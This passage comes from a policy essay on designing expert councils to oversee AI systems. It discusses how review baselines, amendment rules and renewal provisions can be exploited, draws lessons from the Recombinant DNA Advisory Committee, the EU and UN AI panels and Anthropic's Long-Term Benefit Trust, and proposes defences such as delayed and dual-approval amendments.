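Suppose the approved version completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and each monthly update adds two points. If the company compares each update with the previous one, the increase never reaches the five-point limit, and after a year the model completes 44 per cent. If it compares each update with the approved version, the third update triggers a review at 26 per cent. Only the full council should be able to reset the baseline, because otherwise the two lead members could let the score rise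 in the same gradual way.

The tests must also include enough tasks. If each version attempts 200 tasks and the two scores vary independently, chance alone would raise the score by five points or more in about one in ten updates. With 1,000 tasks, this would happen in about one in 400 updates.

Under a similar rule, American reactor operators may alter a plant without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission unless the change meets one of eight criteria, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. An AI council would have to test more, because the effects of retraining are harder to predict.

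Reopening a decision doesn't help once anyone can download the model, so the council should approve a downloadable release only if it would accept that decision as permanent.

### Why the amendment rule comes under attack first

Suppose approving a system takes seven votes, but amending the charter takes only five. Five captured members cannot approve a dangerous system under the existing rules, but they can lower the approval threshold to five and approve it at the next meeting. Requiring seven votes to change the threshold doesn't help if five members can change that requirement. The requirement must therefore be at least as hard to change as anything it protects.

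Members can also get around an amendment rule by reinterpreting the text. In 2013, 52 US senators ended the 60-vote requirement for closing debate on most nominations. Formally changing the Senate's rules could have required a two-thirds majority to end debate, so they voted to reinterpret the existing rule instead. A council's charter should let an outside tribunal settle disputes about what the charter means.

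An appointing authority may find it easier to change a council's procedures than to replace its members. In December 2015 Poland's parliament required 13 of the constitutional court's 15 judges to sit on most important cases and two-thirds of them to agree. The court struck down the law three months later, but the government refused to publish the judgment. The American health department could change the vaccine committee's rules more easily because it could rewrite the charter itself.

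Any three members, the appointing authority or an outside reviewer should be able to propose an amendment to the charter. Companies can comment like anyone else. The secretariat should publish the exact text of the amendment at least 60 days before the vote, with the reasons for it and the names of its sponsors. An official who only wants to reject one opinion should use the override procedure instead of amending the charter.

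Amending the charter should require a two-thirds majority of all seats, not just of the members present. On a nine-member council with a quorum of six, two-thirds of those present could be as few as four people. An amendment should also apply only to cases submitted after it takes effect, so that nobody can change the rules to get a pending application approved.

After a council's rules are amended, readers need to see what changed. When Meta and its trustees amended the trust behind the company's Oversight Board, the published deed listed each change and attached the full amended text (Oversight Board, 2023). One entry just deletes a clause, so a reader would need the old version to know what was removed. A council should publish the old and new wording side by side.

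### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The longest record of a biotechnology council changing its own task comes from the US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg called for a pause in some recombinant DNA experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, to set up a committee on the risks. NIH did so that October, according to a timeline from the National Academies. The next year, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California proposed that research continue with safeguards matched to each experiment's risks.

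The RAC could only advise NIH's director, but its first task was to draft the rules. NIH published them as guidelines in 1976 and revised them repeatedly as the science developed. Almost all of the committee's early members were scientists. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged it to 25 members and brought in people who knew about law, ethics, public attitudes and the environment. This gave people outside the laboratories a say in how much risk was acceptable.

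At first, NIH and the RAC reviewed many experiments one by one. As work continued without the accidents people had feared, NIH exempted categories of low-risk experiments and left most others to biosafety committees at universities and companies. It kept national review for a short list of dangerous work, such as making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors need to treat the infection it causes. The RAC could then spend its time on unfamiliar risks.

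In the 1980s the RAC took on gene therapy and began to review proposed trials in public. The FDA also had to authorise each trial. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee because of this overlap. After objections he kept a smaller committee, but it no longer helped approve trials.

Rules for reopening decisions are of little use if the council doesn't hear about changes and incidents. In 1995, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and the researchers agreed to inject the treatment into the general bloodstream instead of sending it straight to the liver. The FDA later had them change back, and nobody told the RAC. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in the trial in 1999, though the change may not have caused his death. NIH also learned that researchers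 running similar trials had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

In 2013, at NIH's request, an Institute of Medicine committee recommended that the RAC review only exceptional gene therapy trials. NIH adopted a version of this in 2016. In August 2018 it proposed ending the reviews altogether, and it did so the following April after a 60-day comment period. NIH stopped registering gene therapy trials, receiving their safety reports and convening the RAC to examine them (NIH 2019). It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC).

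NIH (2019) argued that existing regulation already covered the reports it was dropping. It added that only about 20 per cent of gene therapy trials had undergone public review, and that local committees, ethics boards and the FDA had always shared responsibility for safety. NIH presented the new role of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) as a return to its original one, a public forum on the safety and ethics of new biotechnology. On this view, the RAC had learned enough about gene therapy to leave its oversight to other bodies.

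In *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, Hammond (2020) wrote that few people outside American science had noticed the committee's elimination. He pointed out that, besides reviewing gene therapy, the RAC had for decades been the highest level of review for contained laboratory experiments with novel risks, and had recommended changes to the national biosafety guidelines. A university's own biosafety committee may know much less about an unfamiliar danger, and its members have to judge their colleagues' projects. The FDA also could not replace the RAC's public discussion, because it examines trials in confidence.

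BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) describes "decades of waxing and waning authority", which fits the record better than a story of steady learning or steady erosion. The early move to categories looks like learning, because it followed experience with the risks and kept national review for the worst cases. Ending duplicate reviews of familiar gene therapies in 2019 was reasonable. The loss of a strong public forum for new dangers is harder to defend, especially since the Center for Genetics and Society reports that NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, later told NExTRAC's members by email that he was closing it after about five years' work.

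No law required NIH to keep either committee, so the official they advised could abolish either one. A council that narrows its work because some risks have become familiar should keep the power to review unusual cases. A law should also guarantee the council's existence, as one does for the reactor committee.

### Who renews the EU and UN panels

The EU's AI panel adopts its rules of procedure by a simple majority of its members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats count. But according to the European Commission, the secretariat, which the Commission's own staff run, must propose the rules and agree to them. The secretariat could therefore stop captured members from rewriting the procedure, but it could also stop independent members from fixing it. For example, if the secretariat were slow to pass on requests for documents, it could block a rule setting a deadline.

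The panel must review its procedure at least every two years and publish the current version. Members also serve two-year terms, so a group that does only the required minimum would review its rules once and might leave before seeing the results. A review after the first year would be more useful. The panel cannot change some of the most important rules, including those on appointment and dismissal, because they are in a Commission regulation.

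The UN General Assembly left open whether the UN panel's terms of reference should continue. It "may" consider this at a high-level review of the UN's digital agreement during the session that begins in September 2027. The panel will have existed for about a year and a half by then, and no outside evaluation of its science is required before governments judge it. The panel's founding resolution also doesn't specify what happens if the Assembly decides nothing.

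If a council expires unless somebody renews it, a hostile government can end it by delaying the vote. Letting the council continue by default means opponents have to openly win a vote to end it, but a useless council may survive for decades. A charter could require a public review every five years and let the council continue until the legislature votes to end it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

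Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trust does not review models and has no authority over daily management. The trust is still a useful comparison for an expert council because it is meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, yet Anthropic created it and agreed to its rules. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

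*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes three ways to amend the trust's original design. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, as a failsafe in case the trustees misused their power. The required supermajority would grow over time, as experience accumulated and the technology became more powerful. It is sensible to make an experiment's rules easier to change at first, since mistakes in them are most likely to appear early.

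*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that the failsafe made the trust weak, but it also records a report that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so would not count towards the supermajority. An earlier version of the company's charter gave the trust more protection, because changing the provisions on the trust also required the approval of 75 per cent of the board, according to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. A board majority elected by the trust could therefore have blocked such a change.

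For years, outsiders could not check the full rules. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that the charter required the trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one. Any way to override the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private. The rules were still undisclosed on 22 October, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed the agreement publicly four days later, with its plan to sell shares. The shares began trading on 19 November.

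By then the company had also asked shareholders to approve special voting rights for its seven founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders' joint company 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including electing the directors the trust doesn't choose. Employees get a separate class of shares with votes only on certain matters.

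The trust's power has no expiry date. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic has in effect written an amendment in advance, so investors and the public can examine it before anyone knows whom it will favour.

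Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that changing Anthropic's structure takes substantial agreement among several parties. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Both can be right, because public investors have little chance of weakening the trust, while the founders and employees could do it if they agreed.

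Employees might refuse, because many joined Anthropic for its stated mission. But they depend on the company for their pay, and often for much of their wealth. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Employees are therefore an unreliable second check on a popular chief executive.

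A trust or council can also lose power without any amendment if it leaves its seats empty. In early October, loops counted only three directors elected by the trust on a board of six, because one of the trust's four seats was empty, and the chief executive could break a tie.

### Delay, dual approval and outside review

A temporary majority can make itself permanent if the council's rules are too easy to change, but making them too hard to change would preserve mistakes. If a charter covered only public releases, for example, the council could not examine dangerous use inside a company, even if its members saw the problem clearly.

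Delaying amendments is a good defence against a faction on the council. Suppose a third of the council's nine seats change hands each year and an amendment must pass twice, a year apart, with seven votes each time. At most six members can take part in both votes, so a faction would need support from at least one new member to pass the second vote. If five votes were enough, and assuming that departures are random and newcomers are honest, a faction of five would have about a 5 per cent chance of keeping all its members for the second vote, and a faction of six would have about a 23 per cent chance of keeping at least five.

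An official who appoints the new members has no such difficulty, since he gains three votes each year he waits. Requiring a second institution's consent is a better defence against him. Suppose the same interest has a 20 per cent chance of capturing each institution, independently of the others. A captured institution supports bad amendments and blocks good ones, and an honest one does the opposite.

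| Institutions that must agree | A bad amendment passes | A good amendment passes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 80% |
| Two | 4% | 64% |
| Three | 0.8% | 51% |

Adding a second institution removes most of the danger, while adding a third mainly blocks good amendments. These figures depend on the institutions being independent, so the second should not share an appointer, a funder or a likely future employer with the council. A national science academy or a parliamentary committee with members from several parties might qualify.

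Outside reviewers can help good amendments pass when they would otherwise stall. In 2010, after critics found an error about Himalayan glaciers in a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN and the panel asked a group of science academies to examine the panel's procedures. The reviewers recommended a conflict-of-interest policy, among other changes, and the panel adopted one the next year. Whoever chooses the reviewers can still influence their findings, and a captured council can ignore their recommendations. The charter should therefore name the reviewing institution, set the date of the review and require the council to hold a recorded vote on each recommendation within six months.

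A founder could combine these defences by dividing the rules into two groups. The council could change page limits, meeting dates and similar procedures by a simple majority after 60 days' notice. Changes to the rules on membership, removal, funding, voting thresholds and the amendment process itself would need seven votes on two occasions a year apart, and the consent of a second institution.

AI can change a lot in a year, so the council also needs a faster way to close gaps in what its rules cover. Six members could immediately extend its reviews to a new kind of system for six months while the full amendment procedure runs. They could not use this power to reduce scrutiny or change the protected rules. The power would still favour stricter review, which can help large companies keep out smaller ones, so the extension should end after six months unless the full procedure makes it permanent.
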